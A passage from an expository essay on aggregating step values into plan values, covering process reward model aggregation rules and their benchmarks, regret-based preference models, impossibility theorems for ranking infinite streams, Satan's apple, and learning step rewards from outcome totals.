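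*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses correctness scores. From the problem and the steps so far, its model estimates the probability that the latest step is free of errors, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. The product penalizes length, which is reasonable for correctness scores. If each step has an independent 2 percent chance of error, a 10-step solution has a 0.82 probability of being free of errors, and a 40-step solution has a 0.45 probability. But multiplying is valid only if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps are correct, and a model that is merely shown those steps may not make that assumption. If a dubious claim lowers the score of its own step and of three later steps that rely on it, the product counts the same possible error four times.

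With promise scores this repetition is unavoidable, because each score is a forecast that already includes the past. Suppose two solutions have these scores:

| | Promise after each step | Product | Minimum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution F | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.3 | **0.9** |
| Solution G | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | **0.216** | **0.6** | 0.6 |

If the forecasts are accurate, F is right with probability 0.9 and G with probability 0.6. The product and the minimum still favor G because they include F's low early forecast, even though F later overcame the difficulty. Promise scores can be combined across steps only by using the changes between them. If the forecast before the start was 0, F's three steps add 0.3 each, for a total of 0.9. Ratios also work, since 0.3 × (0.6/0.3) × (0.9/0.6) = 0.9. Either way, the intermediate forecasts cancel and only the last one affects the result.

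A step can score well on correctness and badly on promise, or the reverse. Restating a hard problem is correct but leaves the chance of solving it as low as before. An arithmetic slip that the solver will notice two lines later is an error but barely affects the outcome. Promise also depends on who continues, so the same half-finished proof may score 0.9 for promise with a strong model and 0.2 with a weak one, although its lines are equally correct.

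Correctness and promise are often confused because promise is easier to measure. Someone has to read a step to label it for correctness, whereas promise can be estimated automatically. A model completes the solution several times from that step, and a program counts how many of these completions, called *rollouts*, reach the known answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by the Qwen team at Alibaba, used eight rollouts per step. The team tried labeling each step with the share of rollouts that succeeded, and also tried a simpler label that counts a step as correct if at least one rollout succeeds. The simpler label still measures promise, since a model can recover from a false step or fail after a sound one.

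The team then trained process reward models on labels from three sources and tested each model in two ways. In one test, the team multiplied the model's step scores to choose among eight solutions to each problem. In the other, the model had to identify the first wrong step in a solution or indicate that there was none.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Right answers when choosing among eight (%) | Finding errors (score out of 100) |
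|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | **65.9** | 40.1 |
| Another language model's judgment | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human judgment | 264,000 | 64.9 | **56.5** |

The models rank in the opposite order on the two tests. Training on rollouts produced the best model for picking right answers and the worst for finding errors, as we should expect if rollouts measure promise. The models differ only slightly at picking answers but widely at finding errors, where the model trained on human labels did best with less than a third as much data.

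Some models meant to score individual steps mostly score the answer. The team examined several public process reward models and found that four of them gave the lowest score in a solution to its final step more than 40 percent of the time. The final step usually contains the answer, so the lowest score from these models often reflects only how they rate the answer.

A step's score can also depend on what comes after it. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from reading a solution forward and backward. Later steps can reveal that an earlier assumption was wrong, but reading backward can also hide an error. In one of the paper's examples, a solution simplifies πr²/(2πr) = 20 to r²/r = 20 and loses a factor of 2. The faulty line scored 0.63 in the backward reading, because everything after it followed correctly. It scored 0.01 in the forward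 reading, and the combined score was 0.18. A high backward score therefore means that the later steps fit this one, which is different from the step being correct or promising.

### Judging part of a plan

People who compare fragments of a plan also seem to consider more than the fragments themselves. Engineers often train agents on such comparisons. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and says which is better, and a program then fits rewards to the answers. Engineers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of its rewards.

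Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this assumption is wrong. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall in one clip, which ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape has cost anything so far, so the partial return favours the car that is about to crash. Knox and colleagues propose *regret* instead, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

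regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V is the best return still available from a state. (This version assumes that every action has a certain result.) Let a crash cost 100 and a scrape cost 1:

| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards in the clip | **0** | −1 |
| Best return available at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Best return available at the end | −100 | 0 |
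| Regret (lower is better) | 100 | **0** |

The escape has zero regret because nothing better was possible. When results are uncertain, regret measures how good the decision was, not how lucky it was, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons of clips from a simple grid world and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. Agents trained on the assumption that people judge clips by regret also behaved more as people wanted. The regret model assumes that people can recognize the best behaviour when they see it, which is plausible in a small grid but less so where the judges lack expertise.

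This is evidence against summing the rewards in a fragment, but not against the additive view of whole plans. If two plans start in the same state, run to the end and have deterministic outcomes, V(start) is the same for both and V(end) is 0, so regret and summed reward rank them identically. The rankings can differ when the judge sees only part of each plan.

The regret of a single step is the amount by which the action falls short of the best available one, and its negative is called the *advantage*. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but engineers assume they judge by partial return, and so mistake the advantages they learn for rewards. When each action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, the advantage equals the true reward plus a potential-based bonus, V(next state) − V(current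 state). Correctly learned advantages would therefore rank complete plans from the same start in the right order, but they don't show what each step is worth, because every step of a perfect plan gets 0.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) objects that regret assumes the judge's beliefs are true. For example, a robot could start on square 2 in a line of six squares, where each move scores −1 and reaching the treasure on square 6 scores 10. One clip shows a single move left, and the other shows two moves right. The partial return is higher for the move left (−1 against −2). Someone who thinks about what comes next will prefer the moves right, because they leave the robot two moves from the treasure instead of five. But someone who wrongly believes that the line wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the move left.

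If an agent knows that the line does not wrap around and assumes that the judge knows it too, it will conclude that the judge values the left end for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this mistake with the *bootstrapped return*,

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) + V(s_T),

where V is whatever the judge expects to follow, right or wrong. In the example, the moves right are worth −2 + 8 = 6. The move left is worth −1 + 5 = 4 to a judge with true beliefs and −1 + 9 = 8 to one who expects the line to wrap around. Both judges have the same r and differ only in V.

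Their Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which an agent can separate the two. The judge's preferences over endless futures must come from some reward function. The judge must also compare fragments by imagining how each one continues, using the same beliefs about the environment and the agent's behaviour every time. Under those beliefs, a fragment's effect must eventually fade. If these conditions hold, some r and V fit all the judge's comparisons of fragments, and any r from such a fit ranks the endless futures correctly, even if the judge's beliefs are false.

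Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea on two simulated judges who wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid. One judge believed that the grid wrapped around. After roughly 15,000 comparisons, a program recovered the shared reward from either judge's noisy choices, with an average error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same place, because V then cancels. The method also works if people judge only by partial return, since V can be 0 everywhere. The experiment doesn't show that real people hold one consistent view of the future, and their neglect of duration when they judge painful episodes is a reason to doubt that they do.

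### Tests of aggregation rules

If the rule for combining step scores should fit what the scores measure, a plan should be rated by the product or minimum of its correctness scores, or by the last of its promise scores. Engineers reached both conclusions largely by trial and error. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared feedback on final results with feedback on each step. It used human labels and scored a solution by the product of its steps' scores, a method many later papers copied. By 2024, some researchers who trained on rollouts had found that the last score worked better for their models.

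*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compares the rules directly. Two language models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, generated the solutions, and a process reward model chose among eight solutions to each problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over seven problem sets. The "filtered" scorer learned from rollout labels that a second language model had confirmed.

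| Labels used to train the scorer | Solutions from | Last score | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 7B model | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Human | 7B model | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** |
| Filtered | 7B model | 66.1 | **67.6** | 67.1 |
| Rollouts | 72B model | 69.3 | **69.5** | 69.4 |
| Human | 72B model | 68.6 | **69.4** | 69.2 |
| Filtered | 72B model | 69.5 | **69.9** | 69.7 |

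The paper concludes that the last score works best for scorers trained on rollouts, and the product or minimum for scorers trained on human or model judgments. The smaller model's solutions fit this pattern, but the last score loses its advantage on the larger model's solutions. There, two public scorers trained on rollouts did best with the product, which beat the last score by 2.8 and 1.8 points.

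Much of the discrepancy comes from MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics, where the last score does badly with almost every scorer. For the rollout scorer and the larger model's solutions, the last score beats the product on five of the six other sets, with an average of 68.4 against 67.8, but loses on MMLU STEM by 74.9 to 79.7. MMLU STEM also accounts for most of the product's lead with one of the public scorers and all of it with the other. The theoretical prediction therefore fits the results fairly well on ordinary mathematics problems but poorly on multiple-choice questions, so an average over both is a weak basis for choosing a rule.

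For each scorer in the table, the best rule beats the worst by at most 1.5 points. Replacing the filtered scorer, which has 7 billion parameters, with a version ten times larger raised the product rule's result on the smaller model's solutions from 67.6 to 69.3. Taking the most common of the eight answers, without any scorer, was right 66.2 percent of the time on those solutions and 70.2 percent on the larger model's. Both figures are higher than the rollout and human scorers' results under every rule.

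Other tests also find small differences. Zhang and colleagues used their bidirectional scorer to compare four rules for combining step scores in 54 settings, which covered three language models as scorers, three training methods, three sources of solutions and two sets of problems. On average, the mean gave 47.5 percent right answers, the minimum 47.3, the product 47.0 and the maximum 45.9. They kept the minimum anyway, because one error invalidates a proof. But that argument is weak for scores learned from rollouts, as theirs were, and they did not test the natural rule for such scores, which is to use the last one. The maximum did surprisingly well for a rule that ignores every step except the best. In a proof, one excellent line should be almost no evidence about the quality of the others, so these scores probably reflect a general impression of the whole solution.

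*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested five rules for combining step scores on problems that involve images, using a scorer trained to predict whether each step is correct. The geometric mean gave the highest share of correct answers for solutions from each of three language models, at 41.7, 46.8 and 55.2 percent. A rule based on how far a solution gets before its first error came second each time, less than a percentage point behind. A weighted average that favours later steps came last, at 39.5, 44.0 and 52.5 percent. This agrees with the theory, since a late step has no special importance when the scores measure correctness.

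*PRISM* gives the final answer priority over the steps, much as SWE-TRACE does with software test results. It scores a solution below 0.3 if its model judges the final answer wrong, and at least 0.5 if the model judges it right. This avoids having to decide how many good steps make up for a bad answer, but the score then depends heavily on the model's single judgment of the final answer.

### Different solutions with the same accuracy

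Counting right answers can hide how much the rule matters. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, gave different rules the same 32 solutions to each problem, with the same step scores, and recorded which solution each rule chose. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH-500, a harder set. With a process reward model from the Qwen team, the product and the geometric mean gave these results:

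| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 500 |
| Right answers, product | 447 | 372 |
| Right answers, geometric mean | 447 | 369 |
| Problems where the rules chose different solutions | 121 | 216 |
| … and both answers were right | 107 | 149 |
| … and both answers were wrong | 8 | 54 |
| … and only one answer was right | 6 | 13 |

The rules disagreed on 43 percent of the MATH-500 problems, but their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The choice between them hardly matters here to someone who only needs the answer, but it may matter to someone who will read the solution, learn from it or use it to train another model.

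Zheng also tested whether leaving out steps can raise a solution's overall score under each rule. In a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, deleting the third step raises the product from 0.454 to 0.648 and the geometric mean from 0.821 to 0.865, if the other scores stay the same. The product rises whenever the deleted score is below 1. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted score is below the geometric mean of the whole solution, and the minimum rises only if the deleted step was the only one with the lowest score. In practice the other scores can change as well, because a good scorer should mark down the steps that depended on the missing one.

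To test which effect is stronger, Zheng removed a necessary step from a solution, left the final answer in place and had the scorer grade the shortened version. Zheng then replaced one of the 32 candidates with this version and recorded whether each rule's choice changed. The product's choice changed more often than the geometric mean's in all 14 combinations of seven scorers and two problem sets, by an average of 9.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.5 to 10.9). The difference was statistically significant in 11 of the 14. The product's choice also changed more often than the minimum's, by 10.1 points, and the last score's, by 12.7 points.

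The effect was much smaller with the Qwen scorer. On GSM8K, the choice changed on 12 of 397 problems under the product and 7 under the geometric mean. On MATH-500, it changed on 17 and 11 of 302. The difference between the two rules is not statistically significant on either dataset (p = 0.06 and 0.07). These counts exclude cases where either rule had originally chosen the replaced candidate, so every change was a switch to the solution with the missing step. The scorers did respond to the gaps, since removing a needed step raised the product less often than removing a redundant one.

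Evidence is mixed on whether it matters to readers when a rule switches to a solution with a gap. Annotators compared the two rules' choices in 200 cases selected because the deletion had made the rules disagree. A majority preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 cases and the product's in one, and had no preference in 84. In 374 of 420 comparisons from unedited solutions, a majority had no preference. The deletion test therefore reveals a weakness in the product that seldom makes a visible difference in ordinary use.

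The test used solutions from only one language model, and all the problems were mathematical. Some of the seven scorers were general reward models that Zheng had adapted to score steps, and the largest effect came from one of these. The results don't show that a more stable rule leads to more right answers, and on MATH-500 the product could still be up to two percentage points more accurate than the geometric mean.

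## Can plans without a last step be ranked?

Some plans have no last step. A thermostat keeps a room warm for as long as someone lives there, and an agent that watches a server for faults never finishes. If we treat such a plan as an endless sequence of step values, their sum may not be finite. A plan worth 1 at every step and a plan worth 2 at every step both have infinite totals, so we can't use the totals to show that the second plan is better.

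Discounting keeps totals finite, but it can favour plans that end badly. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, gives the example of a forest. If people cut wood slowly enough to preserve the forest, every generation gets 0.25 forever. Alternatively, eight generations get 0.1 each and the next eight get 1 each, but this destroys the forest and every later generation gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, destroying the forest is worth 3.02 and preserving it 2.50. Raising the discount factor only delays the felling. With a factor of 0.99, waiting 79 generations and then felling over the next 79 is worth 30.2, against 25.0 for preserving the forest.

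### Two demands that conflict

Economists have studied endless sequences since the 1920s, usually with generations in place of steps. Much of their work concerns two demands. *Strong Pareto* requires that improving one step while leaving the others unchanged improves the plan. *Finite anonymity* requires that swapping the values of two steps leaves the plan equally good, which for a single agent amounts to perfect patience.

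The sum meets both demands for plans with the same finite number of steps. The discounted sum violates finite anonymity, because with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 at the first step and 0.9 at the second.

In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) studied endless plans whose step values lie between 0 and 1, and measured the distance between two plans by their largest difference at any one step. He showed, in a theorem he credited to Yaari, that no complete ranking of these plans meets both demands and is continuous under this distance. Continuity here means that if every plan in a sequence is no better than X, and the sequence gets closer and closer to Z, then Z is no better than X.

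The following plan shows the conflict:

0; 1; 1/2, 1; 1/3, 2/3, 1; 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1; …

The plan opens with 0, then climbs to 1 repeatedly, first in one step, then in two, then in three, and so on. In the climb with a hundred steps, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1, we can move the final 1 to the start of the plan, shift the other values one place later, and put the opening 0 in the gap. Each of that climb's hundred steps is now 0.01 lower. We only reordered finitely many steps, so the new plan ties with the original. If we use the climb with a million steps instead, each step is only a millionth lower. As we use longer climbs, the reordered plans approach a plan that opens with 1 and otherwise matches the original. By continuity, that plan is no better than the original, but by strong Pareto it is better.

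Continuity is the easiest of these conditions to give up. Lauwers calls it rather technical and notes that it depends on how we measure distance. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped it and asked for a function that gives every endless plan a real number. They proved that no such function meets both demands, even if every step is worth either 0 or 1. An aggregation rule gives each plan a single number, so no aggregation rule for endless plans can meet both demands. The theorem does not rule out rankings that real numbers cannot represent.

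Their proof shows that real numbers cannot represent such a ranking. Each step can be given its own fraction between 0 and 1, with every fraction used. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let plan p score 1 at the steps whose fractions are below p, and 0 elsewhere. Changing one of its 0s to a 1 must raise the plan's number, which leaves a gap between the old number and the new one. If q is larger than p, plan q has infinitely many 1s that plan p lacks, so it is better than plan p even after plan p gains the extra 1. The gap for q therefore lies entirely above the gap for p. Since the gaps don't overlap and each contains a fraction, every real number between 0 and 1 would need a different fraction. There are more real numbers than fractions, so the plans cannot all be numbered in this way.

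### Complete rankings that nobody can describe

A complete ranking doesn't have to come from numbers. In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that complete rankings of endless plans can meet both demands. The proof starts with the pairs of plans that the demands settle. One plan beats another if, after we reorder finitely many of its steps, it is at least as good at every step and better at some step. This leaves many pairs unranked, including 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …. A general theorem guarantees that some complete ranking extends this partial one. That theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections at once without a rule for making them.

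Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that no proof can avoid an assumption of this kind. The argument is simplest for steps worth 0 or 1. Suppose fair coin flips determine every step of two endless plans, and there is a definite probability that the first plan ranks above the second. Reordering finitely many steps never changes the ranking, so a theorem about random sequences implies that this probability is 0 or 1. It can't be 1, because the second plan is equally likely to rank above the first. The two plans therefore tie with probability 1. Now suppose the first step of the first plan is switched to the other value. The changed plan is just as random, so it also ties with the second plan with probability 1, and the two versions of the first plan must then tie with each other. This violates strong Pareto, because they differ only at the first step.

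So the probability that one random plan ranks above another can't exist. Mathematicians call sets without a definite probability *non-measurable*, and the axioms that most of economics uses are not enough to prove that any exist. According to Zame, even with the axiom of choice, nobody can explicitly define a complete ranking and prove that it meets both demands. Lauwers reached a similar conclusion by a different method, using a weaker Pareto condition that requires a strict preference only when infinitely many steps improve.

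Zame also claimed that such rankings leave almost all pairs of plans tied. In a correction with the same title, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample that meets both demands and ranks almost every pair strictly. Zame's other theorems are unaffected. Such a ranking is still no help to an agent, because nobody can write down how it orders the plans.

An explicit rule becomes possible if we weaken strong Pareto further. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, use a condition that ranks one plan above another if it is no worse at any step and better at all but finitely many. They prove that a numerical score can meet this condition and finite anonymity exactly when the possible step values contain no subset ordered like the integers, such as …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. Such a score therefore exists for whole-number grades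 from 1 to 10, but not for a scale that allows every number between 0 and 1.

For whole-number grades from 1 upwards, their rule prefers the plan with fewer 1s, then the plan with fewer 2s, and so on. If the comparison reaches a grade that both plans contain infinitely often, it stops and the plans tie. A plan that alternates between 1 and 2 therefore ties with one that scores 1 forever, which seems unacceptable.

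### Three usable rules

The most common explicit rules give different results when comparing two simple plans. The odd plan earns 1 at every odd step (1, 0, 1, 0, …), and the even plan earns 1 at every even step (0, 1, 0, 1, …).

| Rule | Verdict | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, factor 0.9 | Odd plan, by 5.26 to 4.74 | Equal treatment of early and late steps |
| Long-run average | Tie at 0.5 | Sensitivity to any finite number of steps |
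| Running totals | Odd plan, level or ahead at every point | Completeness |

A plan's long-run average does not depend on any finite beginning, so a plan that earns nothing for a million steps and 1 at every later step ties with a plan that earns 1 from the start. Some plans have no long-run average. If a plan alternates between runs of 1s and runs of 0s, and each run is twice as long as the last, its average keeps moving between about one third and two thirds.

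The *overtaking criterion* compares running totals. The odd plan's totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, … and the even plan's are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …. In the version Lauwers describes, the odd plan ranks higher because it never falls behind and repeatedly takes the lead. A stricter version, which Zame gives, requires the lead to eventually stay above some positive amount. It leaves this pair unranked because the lead keeps returning to 0.

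Lauwers's version meets both demands but leaves other pairs unranked. If one plan repeats 1, 0, 0, 1 and another repeats 0, 1, 1, 0, the first plan's lead cycles through 1, 0, −1, 0, so neither plan stays level or ahead. Bowling and colleagues use the same comparison to extend the Markov Reward Theorem to endless policies when there is no discounting. A complete ranking of finite histories can therefore produce an incomplete ranking of policies. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007) prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that assigning a single number to each plan cannot reproduce the overtaking criterion.

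In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) assigns endless totals values in the hyperreals, which extend the real numbers to include infinite ones. If 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals the infinite number ω, then 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, so earning 2 at every step correctly ranks above earning 1. The odd plan is worth ω/2 rounded up and the even plan ω/2 rounded down. They differ only if ω is odd, and whether it is odd depends on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals, which again requires the axiom of choice. If we accept only verdicts that hold for every such choice, we are back to comparing running totals.

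Running totals also depend on the order of the steps. *Permutation invariance* requires that applying the same reordering to both plans, even one that moves infinitely many steps, never changes how they compare. According to *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024), no complete ranking combines this condition with strong Pareto. The odd and even plans show why. Swapping each odd step with the next one turns each plan into the other, so they must tie in any complete ranking that satisfies permutation invariance. Moving the even plan's first 1 to the odd plan gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Some reordering still exchanges the two, so they must tie again. But by strong Pareto, the odd plan is now better than before and the even plan is worse, so they can't tie both times.

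Permutation invariance is attractive when the values belong to people with no natural order, but much less so when they belong to the steps of a plan, which happen in sequence. The overtaking criterion's dependence on order is therefore a weak objection to using it here, and its incompleteness is a more serious one.

### Satan's apple

Endless plans also cause trouble for agents who judge each step correctly. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but she is expelled from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many.

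In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) assigns values to the outcomes. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and losing the Garden subtracts 10. Satan offers the pieces faster and faster, so that Eve has answered every offer within two minutes. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece adds its value to her total. But if she takes them all, she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing them all would have given her 0.

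Eve's running total rises with every piece, but the penalty depends on the whole sequence, so the loss does not appear in any finite part of it. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this kind of problem a discontinuity at infinity. Unlike the self-torturer, Eve has no cyclical preferences, yet someone could exploit her in much the same way.

Arntzenius and colleagues give different answers depending on how Eve decides. If she chooses all the pieces at once, Satan's argument fails. When there are finitely many complete options, one of them is best, and it must include every piece that is always worth taking. But Eve has infinitely many options and none is best, because a million pieces are better than 999,999 and worse than 1,000,001. She should take some large finite number. With Meacham's values, the first ten pieces give her a value of 0.999.

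If Eve decides one piece at a time, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself. She does well if she can irrevocably commit to stopping after ten pieces. An ordinary intention to stop is not enough, because after the tenth piece the eleventh still looks worth taking. If she can't bind herself and is sure that no choice affects her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. They attribute her bad outcome to her inability to bind herself rather than to irrationality. The commitment must be extremely reliable, because if she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each later piece, she would almost certainly accept infinitely many.

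Meacham argues that a bad result can count against a decision rule even if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Eve knows in advance that her rule will lead to disaster, and she follows it anyway. The argument is persuasive, at least for anyone who has to choose a rule for an agent to follow. The case also supports judging the whole plan first, since Eve can avoid the loss only by choosing a stopping point for the entire sequence and keeping to it.

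### Tasks that continue indefinitely

Reinforcement learning has two standard objectives for continuing tasks, the discounted sum of rewards and the average reward per step (*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, 2025). *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) recommends the average for tasks in which the best policy repeatedly visits the same states.

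Discounting has a natural justification if the task might stop. Suppose the task has a 10 percent chance of ending after each step. The expected undiscounted total then equals the discounted sum with a factor of 0.9, because the second step happens with probability 0.9, the third with 0.81, and so on. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses this idea to connect the two objectives. If the task restarts instead of ending, the average length of a run is 1/(1 − γ), or ten steps here, and the long-run average reward is (1 − γ) times the discounted sum. For the odd plan this gives 0.1 × 5.26 = 0.526 per step. A discount factor is therefore easy to defend when it matches a real chance of stopping, but one that an engineer picks only to keep the totals finite can lead to bad choices, as in the forest example.

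As the discount factor approaches 1, the part of the total that plans share can hide the differences between them. The odd and even plans are worth 5.26 and 4.74 with a factor of 0.9, and 50.25 and 49.75 with a factor of 0.99, so the shared part grows from 5 to 50 while the gap stays near 0.5. *Reward centering* removes this large shared part by subtracting an estimate of the average reward during learning.

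The average has a different weakness when a task has a goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes a robot that could loop forever at a negligible average cost without reaching its destination. Giving the robot a bonus at the destination and then sending it back to the start fixes this, but the size of the bonus can change which route is best. Suppose one route takes ten steps and costs a total of 10, and another takes five steps and costs 12. With a bonus of 11, the ten-step route has the better average, a gain of 0.1 per step against a loss of 0.2. With a bonus of 20, the five-step route does better, with a gain of 1.6 per step against 1.

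None of the impossibility theorems about endless sequences applies to plans with a fixed last step, however distant. Summing the values of the steps gives a complete ranking that rewards every improvement and treats all steps alike. But someone has to choose the last step, and that choice can matter as much as a discount factor. If planners in the forest example add up the benefits over 100 generations, waiting 50 generations and felling over the next 50 gives 55, while preserving the forest gives 25. Over 1,000 generations the totals are 550 and 250, so a longer horizon postpones the felling but never prevents it.

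## Can step values be recovered from verdicts on whole plans?

Often only the finished plan gets a verdict, and anyone who wants step values has to infer them. Suppose a team drafts a report by method A or B, edits it by method C or D, and learns only the final score. Here are two sets of step values that fit the same scores:

| Plan | Score | One set of step values | Another set |
|---|---|---|---|
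| A, then C | 5 | 1 + 4 | 3 + 2 |
| A, then D | 7 | 1 + 6 | 3 + 4 |
| B, then C | 8 | 4 + 4 | 6 + 2 |
| B, then D | 10 | 4 + 6 | 6 + 4 |

We can add 2 to the value of each drafting method and subtract 2 from the value of each editing method without changing any plan's total, so we cannot tell from the totals how much of the value comes from drafting. This doesn't affect the ranking of plans, because B is still 3 better than A and D is still 2 better than C.

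The problem is more serious if the team has only tried A with C and B with D. Scores of 5 and 10 show that changing both methods gains 5 points, but not how much each change contributed, so nobody can tell whether A with D is better than B with C.

### Learning from totals

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies this problem for goals that are sums of step rewards. The learner has a fixed set of trajectories with their total rewards, and a list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It picks the candidate whose sums come closest to the recorded totals, then uses that candidate's step rewards as if they had been supplied with the data.

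Errors in step values can cancel. A candidate set of values that overrates one step by 5 and underrates another by 5 fits every trajectory that contains both, but misjudges a plan that contains only one. The data can rule this out without including every plan we want to judge. With two actions at each of 20 steps, an agent that acts at random produces any given plan only once in about a million trajectories, but it takes each single action in half of them, and Jia and colleagues prove that this is enough to rule out such errors.

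Let C be the largest ratio between how often a new policy takes an action in some state and how often the data contain that action in that state. In the example, C is 2 if there is only one state at each step. With n trajectories of H steps and totals between 0 and 1, the error in the new policy's estimated value is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n),

where N is the number of candidates and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The number of trajectories needed therefore grows with a power of H and not exponentially. Learning from step labels also requires data in proportion to C in the worst case, so outcome labels are no harder to learn from, apart from powers of H.

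The proof relies on the Markov property, meaning that the past affects the future only through the present state. If many trajectories pass through the same state and a candidate's errors before it vary widely, the errors after it cannot vary to cancel them, so the candidate's totals would be wrong. A candidate that fits well must therefore make nearly the same error, say +2, on all the common routes into a state, and nearly −2 on all the common routes out of it. These errors also cancel in new combinations of routes, as the shift between drafting and editing did.

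This argument requires different trajectories to pass through the same states. A robot may reach the same doorway by many routes, but a language model's state is usually the whole text so far, so two solutions with different first lines never reach the same state afterward. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C is then essentially as large as the ratio for whole trajectories, which can grow exponentially with length. They suggest that any observed advantage of step labels probably comes from limitations of the algorithms. That explanation is plausible for robots and games, but less so for written reasoning, unless the learner can recognize that differently worded texts amount to the same state.

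### The price of a single noisy label

Ren and Xie calculate more exactly how much data is needed when outcome labels are correct only on average. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and C is a small constant, getting within ε of the best policy takes about H⁴/ε² trajectories. They prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The corresponding lower limit for step labels is H³/ε², so outcome labels require more data by a factor of H. For a fixed number of trajectories, the error is larger by a factor of √H.

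Their hard case is a chain with one state per step and two actions in each state. A rough calculation shows where H⁴ comes from. The noise in a plan's score can be as large as H, so after n trajectories the average score for each action is uncertain by about H/√n. Mistakes of that size at all H steps add up to a loss of H²/√n, and reducing this to ε takes H⁴/ε² trajectories. If the scores were exact, H + 1 well-chosen trajectories would be enough for this chain. More are needed because each trajectory gives only one noisy score for all its steps together.

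Comparisons of whole plans can replace scores. In the standard model, a plan wins more often the larger its lead in total value. Ren and Xie show that under this model the main dependence on H and C is the same as with scores, apart from constants that reflect how informative the comparisons are. Comparisons cannot reveal an amount added to every plan's total, but that amount does not affect the ranking. Comparisons are least informative when one plan almost always wins, because the results then change little with the size of its lead.

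### Advantages as step rewards

A learner that can restart from any state has a more direct method. It can take an action, let some policy μ finish the plan, and average the results over many such rollouts. This estimates the *action value* Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following μ afterwards. If V(s) is the expected return when μ chooses the action as well, the *advantage* is

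A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The advantage measures how much better the action is than what μ would do on average. Negative regret is the special case in which μ is the best policy. As in that case, when every action has only one possible result, the advantage equals the true reward plus a potential-based bonus, V(s′) − V(s). Along a whole plan these bonuses cancel except for the starting value V(s₀), so the advantages add up to the plan's total reward minus V(s₀). They therefore rank plans with the same start as the true rewards do. If results are uncertain, the same holds for expected totals. Jia and colleagues conclude that the advantage function of any policy, even a poor one, can serve as the step reward, and that small errors in estimating it cause only limited losses.

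Raw action values do not have this property. In an example from the paper, the agent first chooses between two routes, which gives no immediate reward, and then between a good and a bad finish. The rollout policy takes route 1 and always picks the bad finish.

| Plan | True total | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1, good finish | **1** | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = **1** |
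| Route 1, bad finish | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Route 2, good finish | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = **7/6** | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Route 2, bad finish | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

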